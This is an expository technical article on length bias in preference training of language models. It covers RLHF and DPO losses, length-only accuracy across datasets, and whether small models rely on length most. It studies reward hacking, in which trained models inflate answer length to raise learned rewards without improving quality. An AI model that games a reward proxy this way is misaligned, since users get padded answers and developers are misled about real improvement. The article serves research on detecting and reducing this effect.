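# Response length as a shortcut in preference optimisation, and whether small models rely on it most

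## Preference training and the claim about small models

Preference optimisation is a late stage in the training of a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to text and writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. By then the model has learned to continue text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate good answers. In the preference stage, a person, or another model standing in for a person, compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then shifts the model towards the marked answer and away from the other.

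Developers train models on comparisons partly because comparisons are easy to make. Someone who could not write a good summary of a long post can often tell which of two summaries is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes comparisons as often easier and more reliable to give than numerical scores. But a comparison records only which answer the rater preferred, not why. Raters often pick the longer answer, for good or bad reasons, and a model can learn to write at length instead of learning what the raters valued. A further claim is that small models are the most prone to this and learn little besides length. That claim began as a hypothesis drawn from experiments on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and is still best treated as a hypothesis.

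### One label for many qualities

A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. For example, the prompt might be "How long should I boil an egg?" One answer gives seven minutes for a soft yolk and ten for a firm one. The other gives the same times, adds that cold water stops the cooking, opens with a friendly line and is four times as long. The rater chooses the second. The rater may have preferred it for the cold-water tip, the friendliness, or an impression of effort that came from the length alone.

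Each property on which the answers differ is an axis of preference. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, write the ideal judgement as a weighted sum: an answer has a value $z_k$ on each axis $k$, each axis has a weight $w_k$ for the case at hand, and the answer with the larger total wins. In the egg example the chosen answer is ahead by nothing on correctness and by, say, one point each on completeness, warmth and length. The label then implies only that

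$$w_{\text{complete}} + w_{\text{warm}} + w_{\text{length}} > 0.$$

When the preferred answer is both longer and more complete, the choice is consistent with a rater who cares only about completeness or one who cares only about length. Telling them apart would require pairs in which the shorter answer is more complete. Wang and colleagues point out that a model trained on labels alone has to rely on regularities across the whole dataset, so a property shared by many winning answers can gain weight even in cases where it did not matter.

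Researchers who want a separate rating for each quality have to ask labellers for it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had labellers compare pairs of summaries and, under separate instructions, rate summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Under the definition in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), overall quality can include the other three and anything else the judge feels is important. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) starts from the label and uses a language model to guess which features led the annotators to their choice, across style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. These guesses can't be checked against a binary label, because it doesn't record the annotators' reasons.

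The weights may also change from pair to pair without any record in the data. The Anthropic HH dataset, a widely used collection of conversations with an assistant, contains one subset in which raters compared answers for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They proved that, given unlimited data and randomly drawn pairs, a single reward fitted to the mixture ranks each answer by its Borda count, which is its average probability of beating the other answers. Criteria that pull in opposite directions partly cancel in this average, but a property that helps a little under both, as length might, does not.

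### From labels to a loss

To train on labels, one needs a formula that connects them to numbers. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a hidden score, its reward, and makes the probability of winning depend on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $\succ$ means "is preferred to", $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, each answer has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 percent chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has about a 95 percent chance. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the model as a local approximation to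 a more complicated process of judgement, so the model does not require human values to be a single number.

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model, typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one score. Its loss, the quantity that training makes small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

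where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset of pairs, $y_w$ and $y_l$ for the chosen and rejected answers, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over pairs. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. The language model then trains to earn reward without moving too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

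The symbol $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers generated by the model in training. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

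Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

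with $\pi^*$ for that best model. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it drops out. What remains is the implicit reward of an answer, $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the trained model's and the reference model's probability of it. Since the log of a ratio is a difference of logs, it can be written

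$$h_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Putting $h_\theta$ in the place of $r_\phi$ in the reward model's loss yields the loss of Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The difference inside the brackets, the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's, is the margin.

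Small numbers make this concrete. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so whole answers have large negative values. With $\beta = 0.1$:

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −80 | −60 |
| Log-probability under the trained model | −76 | −66 |
| Change | +4 | −6 |
| Implicit reward | 0.4 | −0.6 |

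The margin is 0.4 − (−0.6) = 1.0, so the model's implied probability that the chosen answer wins is $\sigma(1.0)$, about 0.73, and the loss on this pair is about 0.31. Before training, both changes and the margin were zero, and the loss was 0.69. The chosen answer is still far less probable than the rejected one (−76 against −66), but the loss depends only on changes from the reference. A fall of 2 for the chosen answer and of 12 for the rejected one would have produced the same margin. Rafailov and colleagues also showed that each pair's weight in the gradient is proportional to $\sigma$ of the negative margin, which here has dropped from 0.5 to 0.27, so pairs that the model still orders wrongly get the most weight.

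The same table shows that, to reach a margin of 1, the two changes must differ by 10 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only by 2 when $\beta$ is 0.5. A smaller $\beta$ therefore makes the model move further from the reference to reach the same margin, which researchers describe as a larger KL budget. The word "budget" is slightly misleading, because $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference and does not cap the distance. Values of $\beta$ vary in practice. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives $\beta = 0.5$ for DPO on models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, with log-probabilities summed over the whole answer, as in the table, and not adjusted for length.

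None of these formulas has a term for correctness, tone or any other quality of a response. The model can therefore lower the loss by using any difference between the two texts that lets it widen the margin.

### Shortcuts, and what makes one attractive

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. One example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them and misses a cow on a beach. In preference training, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label but is not what the label was meant to express.

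School essays give an everyday example that also involves length. The SAT, an American college entrance exam, introduced a 25-minute essay in 2005. According to CJR's *obfuscate your way to the top* (2005), Les Perelman, a director of undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the scores of published samples into a spreadsheet and concluded that longer essays scored higher whatever the student wrote. He said that grading by length without reading would be right more than 90 percent of the time, though he had only the limited number of essays used to train raters. The College Board, which runs the exam, disagreed with the inference, arguing in reply to a later critic in Good Morning America's *Has Teen Unlocked the Secret to a Better SAT Score?* that longer writing very often conveys nuanced and persuasive arguments more effectively. Both sides can be right, because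 length may go along with quality in most essays and still be the wrong thing to grade.

A trainee who learns to grade from a stack of such essays, already scored but without comments, could use page count as a shortcut. Its predictivity is how often it alone picks the essay with the better score. Its availability is how easily the trainee can extract it and act on it. Page count is much more available than the quality of an argument, because she can judge it at a glance, while judging an argument takes reading and some knowledge of the subject. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) introduced these terms because predictivity alone did not explain which features neural networks use. In its experiments on artificial data, networks sometimes preferred a less predictive feature to a more predictive one when the less predictive feature was available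 enough.

To show that the trainee is grading by length, a test would need to compare a short, excellent essay with a long, rambling one. More essays from the same exam would not reveal this, because length predicts the score there too.

A language model's capacity, or how much it can change in training, can refer to its size, the number of parameters that training may adjust, or the KL budget, which is how far its outputs may move from those of the original model. Developers often freeze the model and train only a small set of added weights, so a very large model can have few trainable parameters. If $\beta$ is also high, the KL budget is small too, and the model has ample capacity in the first sense but little in the other two. A statement about "limited capacity" therefore has to specify which sense it means.

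### The claim in three parts

With these terms the claim about small models comes apart into three statements:

1. Length predicts the label.
2. Training takes up length before other axes.
3. Models with less capacity take up length and little else.

The first claim is about data, and one can check it without training a model, by counting how often a fixed rule such as "the longer answer wins" agrees with the raters. The rule can also favour shorter answers. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) trained a model of 0.6 billion parameters on labels from an automated judge that tended to prefer shorter answers, and the model's answers became shorter.

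The second statement concerns the order of learning and does not follow from the first. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found that chosen answers were only slightly longer on average than rejected ones, by about 5 percent in the HH data and 8 percent in a set of Reddit summaries. Yet their DPO models without a length penalty wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. A small bias towards length in the labels can therefore become a large one in the output. This result is consistent with models learning to favour length early in training, but it does not establish that they do, because the length of a trained model's answers does not show what it learned first.

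Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) made the third statement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They measured how much length explained the implicit reward in models of three sizes, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, and hypothesised that under limited capacity "the model will extrapolate more strongly based on simpler features". By limited capacity they meant a weaker model or a smaller KL budget. They did not mention the number of trainable weights, so applying the hypothesis to that is an extrapolation.

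Park and colleagues also found that a smaller $\beta$, and so a larger KL budget, produced longer answers. This is compatible with their other result about the budget because the two concern different quantities. Answer length reflects how far the model has moved towards verbosity, while length reliance is the share of its learned reward that length can predict. A model on a tight budget may move very little, but mostly towards longer answers.

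The claim that small models "collapse onto one axis" is stronger than what Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2024, which was that models with less capacity rely more on simple features. Collapse would mean that little besides length affects the reward. Suppose length predicted 40 percent of the variation in a small model's reward and 10 percent in a large one's (the figures are invented). The small model would rely more on length, but length would still leave most of the variation in its reward unexplained. Even a figure of 90 percent would not be enough to show collapse. If longer answers in the data also tend to be more complete, a reward that tracks completeness will correlate with length too, much as the College Board said of its essays. Showing collapse would require testing the small model on pairs in which the longer answer is worse on the other axes, and finding that it gives the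 longer answer the higher reward nearly every time.

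## How length comes to predict which answer is preferred

### How much length signal the data hold

In tokens, the small gaps that Park and colleagues found between chosen and rejected answers look like this:

| Dataset | Chosen, mean (median) | Rejected, mean (median) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 79.6 (57) | 75.7 (51) | about 74 |
| Reddit TL;DR summaries | 37.9 (36) | 35.2 (34) | about 14 |

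The gap in HH is 3.9 tokens (about three words), or a twentieth of the standard deviation, which measures how widely lengths vary around their mean. For the summaries, it is 2.7 tokens, or a fifth of the standard deviation. Newer data show similarly small gaps. According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), chosen answers in the preference data for Tülu 3, an openly released model family, average 443.9 tokens and rejected ones average 441.3. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a mean difference of 2.87 words and concludes that length alone can't effectively separate chosen from rejected answers.

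However, a gap between means can understate how well length predicts the label. Suppose the chosen answer is 10 tokens longer in seven pairs out of ten and 20 tokens shorter in the other three. The mean gap is then only one token, but always picking the longer answer is correct for 70 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The proportion of pairs that a fixed rule on length such as this one orders correctly is called the length-only accuracy.

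HH is a real example of this. If the two answer lengths in each pair were independent and normally distributed, with the means and spread above, the longer answer would be chosen only 51 or 52 percent of the time. But in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that the chosen answer was longer in 58 percent of the test pairs in one version of HH.

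Several other works report how often the longer answer won, or give enough to derive it. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports it for three datasets that were labelled in different ways. Human raters compared the answers in WebGPT, a set of long answers to open questions. Upvotes decided the labels in Stack, a set of technical questions from Stack Exchange. For RLCD, a language model wrote one answer under a prompt that encouraged helpfulness and another under a prompt that discouraged it, and the first was labelled as chosen without anyone judging either. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) uses 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from different models. The shorter answer won in 40.3 percent of them, and since the total includes ties, the longer one won in at most 59.7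 percent. For *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys compared model-written legal documents.

| Data | Who or what set the label | Accuracy of "the longer answer wins" |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% |
| HH, test pairs | Human raters | 58% |
| Stack | Upvotes | 59.6% |
| Arena | Website users | at most 59.7% |
| RLCD | The prompt that produced the answer | 63.1% |
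| JudgmentBench | Practising attorneys | about 67% |

These figures are well above chance, but they still leave a third or more of the pairs wrong. For comparison, the 7-billion-parameter reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained on the same data reached 61.5 percent on WebGPT, 70 percent on Stack and 80 percent on RLCD. Counting tokens comes within six points of the reward model on WebGPT but falls 17 points short on RLCD, where the model must be using a good deal of information besides length.

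*PIKA* (2025) examined 5,000 prompts, each with five candidate answers scored by a reward model. The chosen answers were 7.5 percent longer than the rejected ones, the correlation between length and score was 0.31, and the longest candidate won for 30.8 percent of prompts. The paper infers that length is not the dominant factor, which is fair. But if length were irrelevant, the longest of five candidates would win 20 percent of the time, so it won about one and a half times as often as expected.

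The signal does not always favour longer answers, either. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* also describes pairs that the researchers made from weak models' outputs, in which the chosen answers were the shorter ones, perhaps because small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit.

### Raters, judges and fuller answers

Part of the link between length and preference comes from the people who compare answers. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, asked GPT-4 to answer a standard set of 805 instructions, once briefly and once in detail. Human evaluators preferred the brief answers to GPT-4's ordinary ones 10.8 percent of the time, and the detailed answers 61.6 percent of the time.

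When GPT-4 judged the same comparisons, it preferred the brief answers 16.0 percent of the time and the detailed ones 65.8 percent, both slightly more often than people did. Language models used as judges have a reputation for preferring long answers, and individual cases can make that preference look stronger than the overall figures do. For a question about whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 picked an answer several hundred words long, while people picked the more concise one. Hu and colleagues also scored the answers with ten widely used reward models. All ten ranked the brief answers lowest, the ordinary ones next and the detailed ones highest, with average scores of 1.2, 3.2 and 4.1 respectively.

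The size of a judge's length bias depends on the judge and the task. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) compared scores from a panel of language models with those from a human panel on questions about software repositories. The difference between the two panels' scores had a correlation of only 0.18 with answer length, so length accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in that difference. The judge in Qian's experiment even preferred shorter answers. Model-made labels can therefore correlate with length in either direction, and users of a dataset with such labels have to measure the correlation.

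Length can also predict the label when raters don't care about it, because whatever makes an answer better often makes it longer. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models, short texts are more common among the rejected answers, but the paper cautions that this need not indicate a bias towards verbosity. Many of the chosen answers come from large proprietary models, and most of the rejected ones come from smaller models. If the larger models write better and longer answers, length will predict which answer is preferred.

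In *JudgmentBench*, length and intended quality overlap almost completely. For each of 30 legal tasks, Yang and colleagues had one model write documents at three levels of quality by varying its instructions. The document meant to be better was also longer in 99.3 percent of pairs. The attorneys preferred the document meant to be better 66.9 percent of the time, but nobody can tell from these comparisons whether they were responding to its substance or its length.

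### When length is a legitimate axis

Hu and colleagues tried to pull the two apart. They split the quality that a judge $e$ sees in an answer $z$ to a prompt $x$ into two parts:

$$Q_e(z\mid x) \;\propto\; D_e(z\mid x) + H_e(z\mid x).$$

The first part, desirability, covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. The second, information mass, is the amount of information in the answer. They estimate it by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt. Information mass tends to rise with the number of words, and in their account this is the main way length affects which answer is preferred.

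They tested the split by changing one part at a time, with GPT-4 as the judge. They pasted three copies of GPT-4's answer together, which tripled the length without adding information. The repeated answer won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost heavily when their entropy was close to the original's. When they varied only the thoroughness requested in the prompt, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat brief ones.

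So GPT-4 did not prefer answers just because they had more tokens. But the repetition in an answer pasted three times is obvious, and the test can't rule out that GPT-4 favours padding that reads well. Entropy has another weakness as a measure of what readers want, since a paragraph of accurate trivia is as unpredictable as a paragraph of useful advice.

In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues held length roughly constant by comparing each answer with a reference from the same 200-word band instead of one fixed reference. Human evaluators preferred the brief answers 29.6 percent of the time, up from 10.8, and the detailed ones 56.0 percent, down from 61.6. The gap shrank from 51 points to 26, so about half of the human preference for detail disappeared when lengths were similar. The half that disappeared still combines a preference for length with a preference for the extra information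 that longer answers can hold, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that writing a reference to a set length may change its quality.

Users sometimes care about the length of an answer, as when they ask for a one-sentence summary, and a model should then take length into account. Zhao and colleagues, who aim to remove length bias, concede that users may explicitly ask for a longer answer, and that whether human preferences are entirely independent of length remains an open question.

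More often, the user wants content that happens to make the answer longer. In the boiled egg example, the tip about cold water needed a sentence, and a rater might reasonably prefer the answer that included it. A model trained on that preference may learn to add useful tips, but if it learns to write longer answers instead, it can get the same reward by adding a paragraph on the history of eggs. Length is then a shortcut, even though every label in the data was sensible.

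The problem is worse when the longer answer wins without being better on what matters. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) studied pairwise preferences between answers to clinical cases. The winning answers were systematically longer, but preference was negatively associated with the qualities that bear on patient safety. A dataset like this can have the same length-only accuracy as one in which the longer answers deserved to win, because the measure is computed from lengths and labels alone.

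### The causal account in "Loose lips sink ships"

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to state the problem formally. They drew a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In it, the prompt and the answer's content determine the reward that people intend. They call length a confounding factor, which may be correlated with content because the two share a cause, or because annotators lean towards longer texts when the data are collected. The reward model receives the prompt, content and length together and fits whatever matches the labels, so its learned reward depends on length as well as content.

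As with the school essays, more pairs from the same source won't expose this dependence. The problem appears when a language model trains against that reward and starts to write texts unlike those in the data. Shen and colleagues supported this with correlations between reward and length on HH, which ranged from about 0.18 to 0.39 across three reward models. These figures establish an association, but the researchers assumed that length was a confounder and not a by-product of better content.

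Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, later made that ambiguity precise. Their graph separates a contextual signal, which measures how well an answer serves its prompt, from artifacts such as length and formatting, which depend on the two answers alone. They proved that ordinary reward-model training can't always reveal whether artifacts influenced the labels.

The proof uses an extreme case in which the signal (completeness) and the artifact (length) are perfectly correlated. Suppose that in every pair the difference in length, in hundreds of tokens, equals the difference in completeness, in points. A reward of twice the completeness and a reward of completeness plus length then give every pair the same margin, so no amount of such data can distinguish the two rewards. Real datasets are less extreme, but they may contain few pairs that can.

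Liu and colleagues treat length as one artifact among many, which makes their approach more general but assumes that length is unrelated to what the prompt asks for. That is not always true. If a user has asked for a long answer, its length helps meet the request and belongs to the contextual signal.

### How far reward gains came from length

In the same year as Shen and colleagues' causal graph, Singhal and colleagues tested how a language model responds to a length signal in the reward it trains on. They ran RLHF on first-generation LLaMA models of 7 billion parameters for each of their three datasets, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Average answer length grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

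Rewards rose too. To measure how much of the rise was due to length, the researchers sorted the answers from before and after PPO into length bands 20 tokens wide and compared average rewards within each band. If PPO had improved the answers in other ways, rewards should have risen among answers of similar length. On WebGPT, only 2 percent of the gain remained within bands.

Answers from before and after PPO hardly overlapped in length on WebGPT and Stack, so comparing them within length bands is unreliable. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. The share not due to length was then 15 percent on WebGPT, 57 percent on Stack and 19 percent on RLCD. Stack's share may be higher because its answers started close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

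They then discarded the learned reward and trained on length alone, with

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

which is highest when the answer has the target length $L$. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A set of automated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared the results with answers from the model before PPO:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
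|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reward gain not due to length (standard PPO) | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after PPO on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after PPO on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight answers, without PPO | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward based only on length, with no information about quality, did about as well as one learned from tens of thousands of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the automated annotators may favour long answers, but the last row of the table suggests that this is not the whole explanation. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers gave an average of 141 tokens and no advantage, while PPO on length alone gave 118 tokens and won 56 percent of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the model lengthens its answers by being more descriptive.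 When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53 percent on WebGPT and 51 percent on RLCD, though it hardly changed on Stack. Training for length can therefore also add some content.

Later results are less stark. Hu and colleagues compared Tülu 2 models before and after DPO, which lengthened their answers from roughly 190 words to 275. Against a fixed GPT-4 reference, DPO raised the win rate by 4.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 6.5 for the 13-billion and 8.3 for the 70-billion. Against references of similar length, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. Between two thirds and five sixths of the improvement remained, and the share was greater for larger models. Win rates and rewards are different measures, so these results do not refute the 2 percent figure for WebGPT, but they show that preference training can improve answers in ways that length does not explain.

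Newer reward models still rely on length, though. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues trained two on HH, one built on Qwen2.5-7B and the other on Gemma2-9B. The Qwen model ordered 80.7 percent of test pairs correctly when the chosen answer was longer, but only 56.9 percent when it was shorter. The Gemma model's figures were 80.9 percent and 47.6 percent, so it did worse than chance when the chosen answer was shorter. The reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. Most of this work measures the linear correlation between length and reward, which can therefore understate how much a reward model depends on length.

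## How the pairwise loss turns length into reward

### A reward that adds up over tokens

A separate reward model outputs one score for an answer, however long the answer is. DPO's implicit reward instead adds up over the answer's tokens, as log-probabilities do:

$$h_\theta(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. A term is positive if training has made that token more likely at that position, and negative if less likely. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that summing the terms assumes every token matters equally to the quality of the answer.

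The margin is the difference between two such sums, and the longer answer's sum has more terms. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.02, both in a chosen answer of 300 tokens and in a rejected one of 100. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.2, so the margin is 0.4 even though both answers gained the same amount per token. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, call the reward overestimated in this case and underestimated when the chosen answer is shorter. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, gives much the same reason for averaging over tokens instead of summing.

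However, extra tokens add reward only if the average term is positive. If training had lowered every log-probability by 0.02, the rewards would be −0.6 and −0.2, so the longer answer's reward would be 0.4 lower. This case is realistic. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) applied DPO to a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 pairs scored by GPT-4, and found that token probabilities generally fell.

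*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) plots the DPO loss during training for 1,000 random pairs, and the loss is larger when the chosen answer is longer. One would expect this if the average term were negative, because a long chosen answer would then have a small or negative margin. DPO gives more weight to pairs with small margins, so it would give the most weight to pairs that favour length.

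Lu and colleagues also conclude that long chosen answers dominate training, but they attribute this to margins that are too large. That explanation is harder to reconcile with the weights, which shrink as the margin grows. The extra tokens in a long answer would have to more than make up for the smaller weight. Lu and colleagues took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter, and reported that the rewards were biased accordingly. But pairs in which the shorter answer wins may also differ in content, so the comparison doesn't isolate length.

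### A length preference in one adjustable number

The token sum also shows how little a model has to learn to prefer length. Suppose a reference model ends its answer with probability 0.01 at each step and otherwise writes another token. Training halves that probability to 0.005 and changes nothing else.

Consider an answer of $n$ tokens followed by a marker that ends it. At each of the $n$ tokens the model continued, which was slightly more likely after training (0.995 instead of 0.99). At the end it stopped, which was half as likely. The log-ratio is therefore

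$$n \log\frac{0.995}{0.99} + \log\frac{0.005}{0.01} \approx 0.00504\,n - 0.693.$$

This is a straight line in length. With $\beta = 0.1$ it gives these rewards:

| Tokens before the end marker | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.44 | −0.044 |
| 100 | −0.19 | −0.019 |
| 200 | 0.31 | 0.031 |
| 400 | 1.32 | 0.132 |

Comparing two answers cancels the constant −0.693, so the margin depends only on the difference in their lengths. The mean length of the model's own answers, counting the end marker, doubles from 100 tokens to 200.

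Training can produce all this by changing one number, the score from which the model computes the probability of ending its response. A model of any size has this score and can change it without learning anything about accuracy or tone. So even the smallest model can learn to favour length, but the illustration doesn't show that a small model is more likely to do so than a large one.

Real models are more complicated because their probability of ending a response depends on what they have written so far. Still, Liu, Liu and Cohan found that DPO changed the probabilities of a small proportion of tokens far more than the rest, and that this proportion grew when $\beta$ was smaller. A large change to the end marker alone would fit that pattern.

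### Whether the gradient favours longer answers

A well-known argument holds that DPO is biased towards length even apart from the data. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced a variant called LD-DPO, differentiated the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two answers. The ratio of the derivatives is the inverse of the ratio of the probabilities:

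$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right| \Bigg/ \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}.$$

Each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so a longer answer is usually much less probable. If the chosen answer is longer, the loss therefore has a much larger derivative with respect to that answer's probability, and Liu, Bai and colleagues infer that training concentrates on making the answer more likely. If the rejected answer is longer, they infer that training concentrates on making it less likely, which doesn't ensure that the model will prefer the short one. On this account, the model learns to write longer answers from the first kind of pair but doesn't learn to write shorter ones from the second.

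The formula is correct, but the inference depends on measuring change in raw probability. In the worked example from the first section, the trained model's log-probabilities were −76 for the chosen answer and −66 for the rejected one, so the ratio of the derivatives is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. But adding a fixed amount to a tiny probability is an enormous relative change, and training doesn't particularly tend to make such changes.

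The result is different for log-probabilities, which are what the loss contains. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to $\log \pi$ is $\pi$ times the derivative with respect to $\pi$, and the ratio cancels. Writing $m$ for the margin,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} = +\beta\,\sigma(-m).$$

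The two are equal in size. In the worked example, where the margin was 1, both are about 0.027. What training actually adjusts is the parameters, and the gradient with respect to them, which Lu and colleagues also write out, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

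The ratio of probabilities doesn't appear here either. The LD-DPO argument therefore shows that the loss is steep in the raw probability of an unlikely answer, whether the answer is unlikely because it is long or because its words are rare. It doesn't show that DPO pushes harder on the longer answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that the derivatives with respect to log-probabilities are unequal, but this is true only of the derivatives with respect to probabilities.

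Length can still have an effect through the parameters. The gradient of an answer's log-probability is a sum over tokens, and *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) proves an upper bound, proportional to length, on the difference between the two answers' gradients. Long answers can have larger gradients but need not, because the contributions of different tokens may cancel.

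For the end-of-answer illustration, one can work out the effect exactly. Let $a$ be the score that sets the ending probability, with $p = \sigma(a)$. The log-probability of an answer of $n$ tokens is $n\log(1-p) + \log p$, and its derivative with respect to $a$ is $(1-p) - np$. Subtracting the rejected answer's derivative from the chosen one's leaves

$$-\,p\,(n_w - n_l),$$

where $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the two lengths. A chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one thus lowers the score, and one that is 100 tokens shorter raises it. At the start of training, when every pair has the same weight, the two effects are equal. There is no sign of the asymmetry that Liu, Bai and colleagues describe.

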